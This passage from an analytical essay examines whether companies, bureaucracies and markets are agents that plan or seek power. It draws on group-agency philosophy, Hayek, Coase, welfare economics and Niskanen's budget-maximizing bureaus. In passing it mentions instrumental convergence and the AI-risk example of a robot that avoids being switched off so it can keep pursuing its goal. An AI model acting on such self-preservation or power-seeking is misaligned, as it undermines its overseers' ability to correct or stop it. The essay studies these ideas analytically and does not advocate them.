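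In a large company, this check may be weaker than it sounds. The sales department adopts a forecast, the engineers approve an estimate of what the factories can make, and a planning office combines the two several months later. Anyone who reads the plan can see what it requires, but the planning office may not feel entitled to overrule the forecast, and the sales department may think the size of the factories is none of its business. They could all go along with a plan that none of them would have chosen, because each of its premises had been properly approved.

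### Whether a company is more than its people in their roles

An individualist accepts all this about voting but denies that it reveals a further agent. Kirk Ludwig defends a detailed version of individualism in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). According to Roth (2023), a reviewer of a rival theory, Ludwig holds that all the members of an institution are agents of whatever it does, and he uses proxy agency to explain how. In proxy agency, one person's act counts as something that others do because of the role they have given her, as when a lawyer signs a settlement for her clients. On this approach, "the company decided to expand" means that A, B and C voted as directors, under rules that gave their votes this effect.

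List replies with the impossibility theorem. He accepts that the members' attitudes and actions, together with the organization's structure, may fully determine what the group judges. But the group's judgment on a question need not depend only on the members' views on that question. Asking the directors whether they favor expansion won't reveal whether the company does, since the company's position may also depend on what they think about the rival.

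The reply works against the idea that a company thinks whatever most of its members think. It is less effective against Ludwig, because his account already includes the roles and rules. Someone who knew how each director voted and which procedure the board used could work out the company's decision without supposing that the company had a mind. List can still say that nobody could explain a company of fifty thousand people this way in practice. That seems true, and it is a good reason to keep talking about what companies want. Whether it is also a reason to believe that they literally want things depends on how strongly the usefulness of talking about something supports the belief that it exists, and philosophers disagree about that in many other cases too.

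The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, gives a more concrete argument for group agents. He points out that Apple could not have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. This is right, but Ludwig does not identify a company with its founder or any other single person. Kuipers himself allows that the firing could be seen as the outcome of politics among Apple's senior managers. He compares that process to neurons that excite and inhibit one another until one signal dominates, after which we say that the person decided. The comparison helps explain how many small processes can add up to one decision, but Apple's managers, unlike neurons, had their own opinions about Jobs.

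Others argue from responsibility. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet, as List recounts, no individual was held as legally responsible as seemed fitting. List thinks members can share responsibility for what an organization does if they carried it out, authorized it or designed the organization, but that their shares may add up to less than the blame we would give one person who did the same thing. In *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), he argues that holding the organization itself responsible could avoid such gaps, and that this supports making companies criminally liable.

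But a lack of people to blame does not make the organization an agent that can be blamed. List acknowledges this with the example of a hurricane, which can do great damage without being responsible for it. To hold an organization responsible, he requires that it be able to make moral judgments about its choices, have the information it needs to make them, and control what it does. An individualist might also say that the people who ran the ferry company deserved more blame than the law gave them.

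This dispute matters less for the planning criterion than one might expect. Ludwig and List could agree on what the board decided, how the directors reached the decision and what the staff will do next. If Ludwig is right, the directors and others acting in their roles do the planning, but it is still planning and has the same effects on the rival.

### Intentions without beliefs

Michael Bratman takes a position between these two in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). Like an individualist, he starts from the plans of individual people, but he concludes that institutions really have intentions. Roth describes how he reaches that conclusion.

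When two friends paint a house together, each intends that the two of them paint it, and they fit their plans together. Bratman calls this a shared intention. The employees of a large institution do not all share an intention, so he treats the institution as a set of modules, such as committees and departments, connected by social rules. People within a module may share intentions. Bratman borrows the idea of a social rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom it is more than a regular habit because people also use it to criticize themselves and one another. Rules of procedure settle what happens when the modules conflict. A core of people share a policy of following these rules, and others go along because it is convenient or because resisting would leave them worse off.

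Finally, Bratman says that the procedure's output counts as the institution's own intention if it functions as an intention does in a person. Suppose a town council votes to build a bridge. One member wants the construction jobs, another wants less traffic in the center, and a third is returning a favor. Officials then buy land for the bridge and turn down a marina planned for the same stretch of river. The vote has led the town to secure the means and rule out a conflicting project, so on Bratman's account the town intends to build the bridge, even if it has no reason of its own for building it.

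This is a thinner kind of agency than List and Pettit's, which requires a reasonably coherent set of judgments behind the decision. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) describes Bratman's institutions as agents that form only a limited range of mental states and can act for literally no reason. Roth wonders whether such a state is an intention at all, since a person's intentions sit among many beliefs and desires that help make sense of them. Bratman answers that an institution does have such a background, spread across the minds of its members. *Bratman on institutional agency* finds this answer inadequate because it leaves Bratman without a plausible account of what evidence an institution has, what it believes and why it acts. People need to know these things when they judge an institution's conduct.

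Bratman's account also separates foresight from commitment, which Carlsmith's definition of planning combines. In the town, the engineers may know how high the river rises in spring, while the council's decision keeps the money and land set aside for the bridge. The foresight is mostly in people's heads, but the commitment belongs to the institution and can continue when individual views change. If a new road relieves the traffic, the member who wanted the bridge for that reason may change her mind, but the other two still have their reasons, and the town goes on building.

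Turnover can widen the gap. Roth suggests that later generations may be coping with their predecessors' institutions more than participating in them. An official who inherits the bridge project might keep it going without knowing why anyone wanted it.

### Group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence

List proposes that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social hardware instead of electronic hardware. The idea follows from his definition of agency, which does not depend on what an agent is made of. Animals meet it with brains, robots with circuits, and companies with people who follow procedures. List borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other social procedures that resemble computer programs. The philosopher Kendy Hess took up a similar theme in her keynote at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective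 Agency*, a 2025 workshop at the University of Oxford. The keynote's title described organizational structure as "AI technology".

The parallel helps explain how a system combines information. Companies and AI systems both tend to draw on several sources, and both need to keep their conclusions consistent and revise them when the facts change. The discursive dilemma could therefore arise without human directors, for example among AI agents that vote on the premises of a shared plan.

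List also describes two ways the parallel fails. A company can't act unless some of its members act, but an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. And a company's judgments and actions are partly made up of its members', whereas engineers only cause an AI system's states, much as parents influence a child who grows up to make her own decisions. Kuipers adds that most of a company's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills, so if they all left, the remaining files might not be enough to run it.

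List thinks that well-organized companies can also respond to moral reasons. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons in return. List does not rule out that a company is conversable only because its employees are. But he thinks what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that an AI system might respond to reasons by some other means. This seems right in principle, but a company can get much of this ability by hiring people who already have it, whereas the developers of an AI system have to produce it.

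The difference affects what List asks of regulators. He would let powerful organizations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. He would apply a similar rule to autonomous AI systems, but would also accept an arrangement that transfers full responsibility to their legal representatives. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his proposal, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. A company at least has a familiar way to start, since it can set up an ethics committee and appoint people who already understand moral objections.

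## Markets as optimizers without an agent

Economists credit markets with putting scarce goods to good use, which sounds like the work of a very capable planner. Yet a market has no procedure for reaching a decision, since nobody polls the bakers, millers and shoppers of a city. A board that votes on whether to expand does have such a procedure, and philosophers can argue about whose decision it produces.

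To optimize here means to settle into a state that scores high on some measure, which doesn't require a plan. A soap film stretched across a bent wire settles, without foresight, into a shape with less area than any nearby shape. Proving that markets optimize therefore wouldn't show that they plan.

### How news about tin spreads

Hayek (1945) wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* while economists were arguing about whether a central authority could run an economy, and he thought much of the argument misdescribed the task. If one mind knew everybody's wants, every resource and every method of production, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But nobody has or could have all that knowledge, which is scattered among many people in often contradictory bits. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another earns his living by knowing which cargo ships have space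 to fill. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. It also can't reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because somebody finds a new use for it or a source of supply disappears. Firms that use tin economize on it, some switch to substitutes, and the people who were already using those substitutes have to economize in turn. Hardly any of them know the cause, and they would act the same way in either case. Hayek compares a producer who follows prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He claims only that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that they adjust perfectly.

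He also describes competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", by which he means the separate plans of the people who use tin. Each plan covers only one firm's affairs. A canning company that switches to thinner tin plate does it to save money, and its managers probably give no thought to where the saved tin should go. This differs from distributed planning toward a shared goal, as in the imaginary relief agency, whose depots were all trying to feed the same country.

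Markets pass the foresight test, since prices often move on news before anyone has suffered a loss. If traders learn in March that a large tin mine will close in June, those who own tin will hold some back to sell after the closure, and the price will rise in March. The traders have foresight, and they make money if they forecast well, but it is harder to say whether the market itself has any.

### Why firms exist

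If prices coordinate production so well, the existence of firms needs explaining. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because somebody told him to, not because wages have risen there. Price movements direct production outside the firm, while a manager directs it inside. Coase quotes the economist D. H. Robertson, who called firms "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

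Coase explains the islands by the cost of using prices. Somebody has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, for pay. This is most useful when the employer can't say in advance what she will need. A workshop owner who hires a welder for a year doesn't have to know in January what will need welding in October. A firm tends to grow until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the same transaction on the market. It doesn't take over the whole economy because managers become less efficient, and make more mistakes about where to use resources, as they organize more transactions.

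The boundary between firm and market is not sharp. A department store can assign floor space to its sections by order, or it can let them bid for it. Intel's rule for factory capacity mixed the two by making products compete for wafers, although managers could have simply decided which products to make. Coase's contrast still shows roughly where the planners in a market economy are. Most of them work inside firms, and their plans cover the firm or a part of it.

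### Ten units of steel

Suppose two workshops share ten units of steel. The first gets a benefit of 20*x* − *x*² dollars from *x* units, and the second gets 12*y* − *y*² dollars from *y* units. Each extra unit is worth less to a workshop than the one before. A clerk at the steel depot announces a price, and each workshop replies with the amount it would buy. The clerk then raises the price by half the excess demand, which is total orders minus ten. If orders fall short of ten, the same rule lowers the price.

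At a price of *p*, the first workshop orders steel until a little more would be worth exactly *p* per unit. This marginal value is 20 − 2*x*, so it orders 10 − *p*/2. By the same reasoning, the second orders 6 − *p*/2. If the clerk starts at a price of 2, the rounds go as follows.

| Price | First workshop orders | Second workshop orders | Total | Excess demand | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
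| 2 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 7.25 | 3.25 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.75 |
| 6 (the limit) | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The gap between the price and 6 halves in every round. At a price of 6, the first workshop takes 7 units, worth 91 to it, and the second takes 3, worth 27, for a total benefit of 118. An equal split would give only 75 + 35 = 110. With five units each, a little more steel is worth 10 per unit to the first workshop and only 2 to the second, so moving some to the first would raise the total. With seven and three, it is worth 6 per unit to both, and no transfer between them can raise the total.

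In every round, each workshop knows its own benefit formula and the latest price. It doesn't know how much steel there is, and it needn't know that the other workshop exists. The clerk knows that there are ten units and how much the workshops have ordered, but not what they use the steel for. Nobody knows the figure of 118 or could show from what they know that it is the best possible. The early orders add up to more than ten units, so the clerk can't fill them and has to keep the steel in the depot until the price settles.

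Engineers use this procedure on purpose and call it dual decomposition. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, present it as a way to break up a large problem whose parts are linked only by something they share. In the steel example, the first step is to subtract a charge for any steel used beyond the ten units:

(20*x* − *x*²) + (12*y* − *y*²) − *p*(*x* + *y* − 10)

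The same expression can be rearranged as

(20*x* − *x*² − *px*) + (12*y* − *y*² − *py*) + 10*p*

The first bracket contains only *x* and the second only *y*, so each workshop can maximize its own bracket without consulting the other. At any nonnegative price, the sum of the two maxima and 10*p* is an upper bound on the best achievable total. This bound is 126 at a price of 2, 120 at a price of 4 and 118.5 at a price of 5. The "dual" problem is to find the price that minimizes the bound. Here that price is 6, which gives a bound of 118. The clerk's rule lowers the bound in every round, although the clerk never calculates it.

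Boyd and colleagues note that economists call this kind of price adjustment tâtonnement, from the French for groping. In this example, a constant step works if it is small enough. If the clerk changed the price by twice the excess demand instead of half, the price would jump from 2 to 10 and back forever.

Workshops may also have a reason to mislead the clerk. Suppose the first workshop never orders more than five units, whatever the price. The price then settles at 2, and each workshop gets five units. The first workshop pays 10 for steel worth 75 to it, a gain of 65. If it had ordered honestly, it would have gained 49 (91 less a bill of 42). The total benefit falls to 110. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with showing in 1972 that traders have this kind of incentive to hide what they want. Sunder also calls tatonnement a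 fiction that teachers use in place of the real process, since few markets have anyone like the clerk.

If an engineer set up the procedure to get the most out of the steel, the clerk and the workshops would be doing something very close to distributed planning. But the same arithmetic can run when nobody has that aim. The workshops may care only about their own profits, and the clerk may only want to clear the depot.

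### What an equilibrium maximizes

The first welfare theorem extends part of the steel result to a whole economy. In a competitive equilibrium, people buy the best things they can afford at the going prices, firms maximize profit at those prices, and supply matches demand for every good. The theorem is that any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off.

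The proof is short if we leave out production. Suppose some rearrangement of goods helped one person and hurt nobody. The person it helps must be getting goods she couldn't afford at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, because anyone whose new goods cost less could have bought them, spent the change on a little more and ended up better off than at equilibrium. Together, the new goods would therefore cost more than everything people own. But the rearrangement only moves around what people own, so the total cost at those prices can't change.

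The theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given, which the first workshop stopped doing when it held back its orders, and that everyone would always like at least a little more of something. It also assumes that buyers know what they are buying and that everything people care about has a price, so a factory can't dirty the neighbors' washing without paying for it. The theorem does not require fairness, and an economy in which one person owns everything and wants to keep all of it is also Pareto efficient.

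Many different arrangements are efficient, and the welfare theorem does not rank them, so efficiency alone is not an objective. Takashi Negishi came closer to one in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), which showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how well she does by her own standards. His result needs stronger assumptions than the welfare theorem does. Utilities must be concave (roughly, extra goods never add more than earlier ones did), and firms must not become more productive simply by growing.

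Each person's weight in Negishi's sum is one divided by the utility an extra dollar would bring her at the equilibrium. An extra dollar usually brings the rich less utility, so their weights are usually larger. For example, if everyone's utility is the logarithm of her bread plus the logarithm of her wine, the weights are proportional to wealth.

The weighted sum of utilities that a market equilibrium maximizes is a poor candidate for the market's objective, because the weights come out of the equilibrium and do not exist before it. If a flood destroys half of one trader's property tonight, tomorrow's equilibrium will maximize a different sum. A person who suffers a setback usually keeps her goal and looks for another way to reach it. Nothing in the market tries to restore the old weights, except perhaps the trader herself. Under Negishi's assumptions, every efficient arrangement maximizes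 some weighted sum, including one that a king picked at random, so the existence of the weights does little to distinguish markets from other arrangements.

The steel example had a definite sum to maximize because both workshops measured benefits in dollars and neither's orders depended on its wealth. In economies where wealth affects what people buy, the sum to maximize is less clearly defined.

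### Consistent shoppers and an inconsistent crowd

The market might still count as a single chooser with its own tastes. Suppose Ann and Ben have 12 dollars each. Ann wants six loaves of bread first and spends whatever is left on wine. Ben wants six bottles of wine first and spends whatever is left on bread. Here is what they buy when bread is expensive and wine is cheap, and then when the prices are reversed.

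| | Bread $2, wine $1 | Bread $1, wine $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 bread, 0 wine | 6 bread, 3 wine |
| Ben | 3 bread, 6 wine | 0 bread, 6 wine |
| Together | 9 bread, 6 wine | 6 bread, 9 wine |

Ann and Ben each choose consistently, but their combined purchases would be inconsistent if a single shopper made them. Together they buy more bread when bread is expensive. At the first set of prices, they have 24 dollars and choose 9 units of bread and 6 of wine, although they could have bought 6 of bread and 9 of wine for 21 dollars. At the second set, they choose 6 of bread and 9 of wine, although they could have bought 9 of bread and 6 of wine for 21 dollars.

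Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu showed that when rational people trade what they own, the total excess demand for each good has to meet few conditions. It must change without jumps as prices change, and stay the same if every price doubles. Its value summed over all goods must be zero, because people spend what they earn. For any pattern with these properties, some possible economy of rational people produces it, as long as we leave out prices very close to zero. Such an economy may have many equilibria, or prices that never settle. Sunder cites Herbert Scarf's 1960 proof that tatonnement can fail to reach equilibrium even in simple economies.

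These results show what is possible, but not that real crowds often behave so oddly. If everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, regardless of wealth, the crowd does behave like one shopper. But real people differ considerably in how they would spend it. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman criticizes the practice of modeling a whole economy as one typical person. He points out that even if the crowd's choices happen to be consistent, the imaginary person who would make them may prefer the first of two situations when everyone in the economy prefers the second. It would be strange to call that imaginary person's preferences the market's objective.

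The three directors whose votes produced a contradiction had a similar problem, since each was consistent but the board was not. To act, though, the board has to notice the contradiction and deal with it, whereas the shops will sell Ann and Ben what they ask for even if the two never meet.

### Traders who bid at random

The welfare theorem assumes that buyers choose the best they can afford. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much a market's performance depends on its traders' intelligence. Sunder recalls that the work grew out of a course on program trading he designed after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code.

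The programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asking prices at any time. A trade takes place as soon as a bid and an ask meet or cross. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. There were twelve traders in each market, and the experimenters tried five patterns of supply and demand. Each buyer had a private value for every unit and earned the difference between that value and the price. Each seller had a private cost. The experiment compared three groups:

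- Graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time.
- "Unconstrained" programs, which called out random whole numbers from 1 to 200.
- "Constrained" programs, which did the same but never called a price at which they would lose money.

None of the programs remembered or learned anything. The measure of success was allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. The students and the constrained programs both came close to 99 percent, and the unconstrained programs did worse. Sunder and Gode suspected a bug and spent months looking for one. They found many, but fixing them did not change the result.

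Random prices can work so well because better trades are much more likely to happen first, even though nobody is looking for them. For example, a buyer might value a unit at 100 while two sellers have costs of 40 and 90. A trade with the lower-cost seller creates a gain of 60, and a trade with the other a gain of only 10. If each seller asks for a random price between her cost and 200, the lower-cost seller will ask for less than 100 about 38 percent of the time, and the other about 9 percent. Sometimes the higher-cost seller trades first, and this is the main way constrained traders lose efficiency. In a simple mathematical model, Sunder finds that such losses reduce expected efficiency to about 80 percent at worst.

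Later work has weakened some of the original claims. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the programs' average prices can miss the equilibrium by a wide and predictable margin when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Ladley reports a study in which efficiency fell when traders could take part in several linked markets. Wright and Wellman used machine learning in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* to find strategies that do better than random bidding, so traders who could learn would probably stop bidding at random.

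Gjerstad and Shachat make the most direct attack in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, where they deny that prices converge at all in these simulations. They ask whether we would say that the wheat price had converged if the day's first three contracts sold for $624, $371 and $736. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that used past bids and asks to learn which offers would succeed.

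Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the claim that the market's rules produce the efficient outcome. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint, which a market might well impose, but the ban reflects the traders' own refusal of deals that would leave them worse off. A market's organizers have no reason to stop a buyer from bringing more money than the goods are worth to her, and they couldn't do it without knowing that value. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already shown in 1975 that random proposals lead to a Pareto efficient result under fairly general conditions, provided that people propose only trades that wouldn't make them worse off.

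This criticism seems right, though Sunder still maintains that the ban on trading at a loss is so weak it is hard to distinguish from the limits a market itself imposes. In any case, a trader who merely refuses to lose money doesn't need to model the market or predict the future, so efficient trading in these simple markets takes very little intelligence and requires no planning.

But the random programs would fail the foresight test. If a mine was going to close in June, they would trade tin in March as before, saving none for later. They could allocate March's tin quite well and still leave the canning companies short in the summer. A market gets its foresight from traders who have it, so allocating today's supply well is not evidence that a market has foresight.

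### What a market has and what its firms have

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires objectives, and models of the world that guide action. A market fits the first requirement poorly. In a case like the steel example, an observer can name a sum that the price process maximizes. In a whole economy, the closest equivalent is Negishi's sum, which changes whenever wealth changes hands, and people's combined choices may not fit any single set of preferences.

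Markets have a better chance of counting as planners under Carlsmith's loose standard, which asks only whether an observer can predict the system by treating it as a planner. Sometimes the observer can. To guess which uses of tin will shrink after a mine closes, it helps to ask which ones a sensible planner would cut. But when a crop failure leaves people without wages as well as food, grain may leave their district while they starve. A planner who wanted to feed people would send grain in. To predict the market, the observer would have to imagine a planner who gives little weight to people without money and whose concern for each person changes with that person's wealth. It is simpler to talk about what individual buyers and sellers will do.

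Traders have models of the world, and prices reflect what they believe. The price of tin for delivery in June is close to a forecast. But a list of prices is a poor model by itself. It doesn't show whether tin is expensive because a mine closed or because someone found a new use for it, or what would happen if every canning company switched to glass. Individual traders may know these things, but they use that knowledge to decide what to buy and sell, and nobody uses it to decide what the whole market will do.

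Strategic awareness is the property that markets most clearly lack. A tin trader may foresee what a tariff would do to her business, but nothing in the market represents the effects of the market itself gaining or losing power, or chooses actions on that basis. When a government bans a trade, a black market often appears because individual smugglers want profit. This can look like resistance, even though none of them needs to care whether the trade as a whole survives. In this respect, a black market is more like the pathogens and computer viruses that Carlsmith sets aside. Competition might still erode people's control over their own affairs, though not through a plan.

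Unlike the market itself, the firms inside it have aims and can plan. When the first workshop held back its orders, it had an aim and a model of how the clerk would respond, and it used them to push the price of steel down from 6 to 2. A trading house that buys up most of the tin in the world's warehouses and waits for the price to rise is planning in the same way on a larger scale. Newspapers might attribute the rise to the market, even though a few people in one office planned it.

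The welfare theorem excludes such firms by assuming that everyone takes prices as given. The more closely an economy fits this assumption, the less any single firm's plan can affect prices. As one firm grows, economic outcomes depend more on what its managers intend. If the management costs that Coase described fell far enough, managers' orders could replace prices through much of the economy.

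## Whether organizations seek power

A firm can come to dominate its market without seeking power, so its size alone proves little. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals have reason to want some of the same things, including survival, resources, autonomy (freedom from outside interference), and protection against having their goals changed. To show that organizations seek power, we need evidence that they act to get or keep these things.

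An organization can come to pursue these things in three ways:

- Planning. Leaders decide that the organization should have more power and work out how to get it. In early 1872, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil bought 22 of its 26 rivals in Cleveland because he meant it to control the city's oil refining.
- Private incentives. Members each gain something from growth, and their separate efforts enlarge the organization even if nobody has decided that it should grow.
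- Selection. Organizations that gather resources outlast those that don't, so the ones we see are powerful whatever their members wanted.

The remedy for an organization's expansion would depend on the cause. New leaders could call off a planned expansion, but they would achieve less in a firm where every department head earns more by hiring. If competition selects for firms that expand, restraining one firm may only make room for a rival that keeps expanding.

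### How long organizations last

People often say that government agencies never die. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the 1923 list, only 27 had disappeared.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that this method favors durable agencies, because one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear on neither list. He instead used the government's own manual to follow agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of 426 had ended. His article gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* uses in its summary.

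Daepp and colleagues did similar work on companies in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015). Many of the companies still existed when the data ended, so they used survival analysis, which counts each of these companies as having lasted at least that long instead of leaving it out.

| Study | Sample | What counted as an end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 | Gone by 1973 | 15% ended in 50 years |
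| Lewis | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 59% ended by the close of 1997 |
| Daepp and colleagues | More than 25,000 listed North American companies, 1950 to 2009 | No longer reporting as a separate listed company, often because of a merger | Half ended within about 10 years |

The two results for agencies conflict less than they seem to. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which also covers agencies created from 1946 to 1997, finds that an agency's yearly risk of ending rises until about five years after it opens, then falls. Many of Kaufman's agencies had already survived their riskiest years by 1923. Lewis also defines an end fairly generously, and government functions seem to outlive the agencies that perform them. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave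 the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

Daepp and colleagues found that a listed company's risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age. About half of listed companies are left after ten years and a quarter after twenty, and a company that has been listed for forty years is about as likely to last another ten as one that listed last year. If companies got better at surviving with practice, older ones should be safer.

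### Surviving and trying to survive

An agency may last without trying to, because the public wants its services or because closing it would be a nuisance. *Political Learning from Rare Events* finds that politicians are less likely to end agencies when the deficit is high, and explains this by the cost of closing them. Lewis finds that an agency is more likely to be closed when its political opponents come to power, which Greasley and Hanretty (2016) describe as a common finding in American research. These findings don't show how hard the agency's staff tried to save it. A short life doesn't show that nobody tried, either, since a firm may fight bankruptcy and still fail.

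Better evidence comes from what an organization gives up when something threatens it. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. After an effective vaccine arrived in 1955, the charity had largely achieved its purpose and could have closed. In 1958 its leaders turned it to birth defects, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. They had a respectable reason, since breaking up a national network of volunteers would have been wasteful. But the charity changed its goal so that it could survive, whereas in the usual argument about AI, a robot stays switched on so that it can achieve the goal it already has, such as fetching coffee.

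Organizations are therefore a poor match for the claim that agents protect their present goals from change. Intel gave up the product that had defined it and remained in business. The people who protect an organization's goals may also be outsiders. Lewis describes how the coalition that creates an agency tries to shield it from later politicians, which political scientists call hardwiring. For example, founders can establish an agency by statute, so that abolishing it requires new legislation. In that case legislators, rather than the agency, plan for the goal's survival, and Lewis's figures suggest that such planning often fails.

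### The budget-maximizing bureau

The economist William Niskanen, a former defense analyst, gave the best-known argument that government offices seek resources, in his 1968 article "The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy" and his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He argues that the head of an office gains pay, perks, reputation, power and patronage as its budget grows, and finds the office easier to run, so even a head who cares mainly about the public will want a bigger budget.

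The official can get it because a legislature gives a bureau one sum for a whole year's work, rather than paying for each unit as a shopper pays for each loaf of bread. The bureau can therefore offer the work as a package and refuse to sell part of it.

Suppose a legislature values the first mile of road repair at $100,000 and each further mile at $1,000 less than the one before. Every mile costs $60,000. The best program is 40 miles, because after that a mile is worth no more than it costs. Those 40 miles are worth about $3.2 million and cost $2.4 million, which leaves the public about $800,000 better off. But the roads bureau offers 80 miles for $4.8 million or nothing. Eighty miles are worth about $4.8 million, so the legislature loses nothing by accepting, but the extra 40 miles use up the public's whole gain, and the last one is worth only about $20,000. Friedman points out in *Why Bureaucrats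 don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau must also exaggerate the cost of any smaller program, or the legislature would ask for 40 miles.

In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry produces 100 units and a bureau produces 167. The bureau produces 200 if it can also pay each supplier the least that supplier would accept.

The argument depends heavily on the legislature being weak. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, shows that the result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor. Miller and Moe note that legislators can remove much of the bureau's advantage by hiding how much they want a service and making the bureau state its costs first. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes, though, that Niskanen's book begins with passive sponsors but later lets them pursue their own interests.

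### What the tests found

The theory that officials try to maximize their budgets can fail at several points, which *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, tests separately. Its chapters examine whether large budgets help officials' careers, what officials believe, how they vote and what happens to spending.

The link between budgets and officials' careers now looks weak. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) accepts evidence that officials' salaries have little to do with the size or growth of their bureau's budget. He suspects that his years in defense misled him, because military officers can be promoted only within their own service, while many civilian officials can move to another bureau.

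Officials' stated wishes don't fit well either. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), Julie Dolan compared the views of senior US federal executives with those of the public on 15 kinds of spending. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives were more eager than the public to raise spending on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Dolan found the same restraint even on spending within the executives' own departments. But a survey answer doesn't commit an official to anything, and one who favors thrift in general may still push for a larger budget for her own office.

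The evidence on spending is harder to interpret. Niskanen's model predicts that a bureau's budget will fall if its work becomes more expensive. In the road example, a rise in cost to $66,000 a mile would shrink the largest acceptable program from 80 miles to 68, and the budget from $4.8 million to about $4.5 million. Thomas McGuire made the first direct tests in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) and found that existing research did not support the model's predictions. Niskanen later judged the evidence on this point mixed but mostly favorable. He conceded that it could not confirm his model, because nobody knows how the public's own demand responds to cost.

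Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half the growth of the public sector. Officials do not necessarily account for the other half, because politicians also gain from spending, and Niskanen admits that no test has separated their influence from that of the bureaus.

He thinks the best support comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's work on school budgets in Oregon and New York. Local officials proposed a budget, and if voters rejected it, spending went back to a fixed base. Where the base was too low to keep the schools running, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than where the base was sufficient. The all-or-nothing offer explains the difference, since voters who faced closed schools would accept a larger budget than they wanted. This shows that whoever writes the proposal has power, but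 not that every official wants the largest budget possible.

By 1996, Niskanen had dropped the assumption that officials maximize their total budget. He now assumed that they want a large discretionary budget, which is the money left over after they have produced what the politicians expect at the lowest possible cost. If the legislature pays $3.2 million for 40 miles of road that can be built for $2.4 million, the bureau has $800,000 to spare. Its head can spend some of it on extra staff and better offices, but she may have to spend the rest in ways that suit the legislators who oversee her, such as placing contracts in their districts. This seems a more plausible account of how officials seek power. If power is a matter of having options, as Carlsmith suggests, spare money brings more of it than a large budget that is already fully committed.

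### Managers who won't return the money

The heads of private firms have similar temptations. Jensen (1986) argues in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers gain from making a firm larger than its owners should want. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers mainly by promoting them, and promotions require new posts. A firm can therefore tend to grow because hundreds of people hope for a better job, even if none of them has a view about how large the firm should be.

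The conflict is worst over free cash flow, Jensen's term for the money left after a firm has funded every project that earns more than the cost of its capital. Shareholders would be better off if managers paid this money out to them, but managers would then have less to spend and would have to ask outside investors whenever they wanted more.

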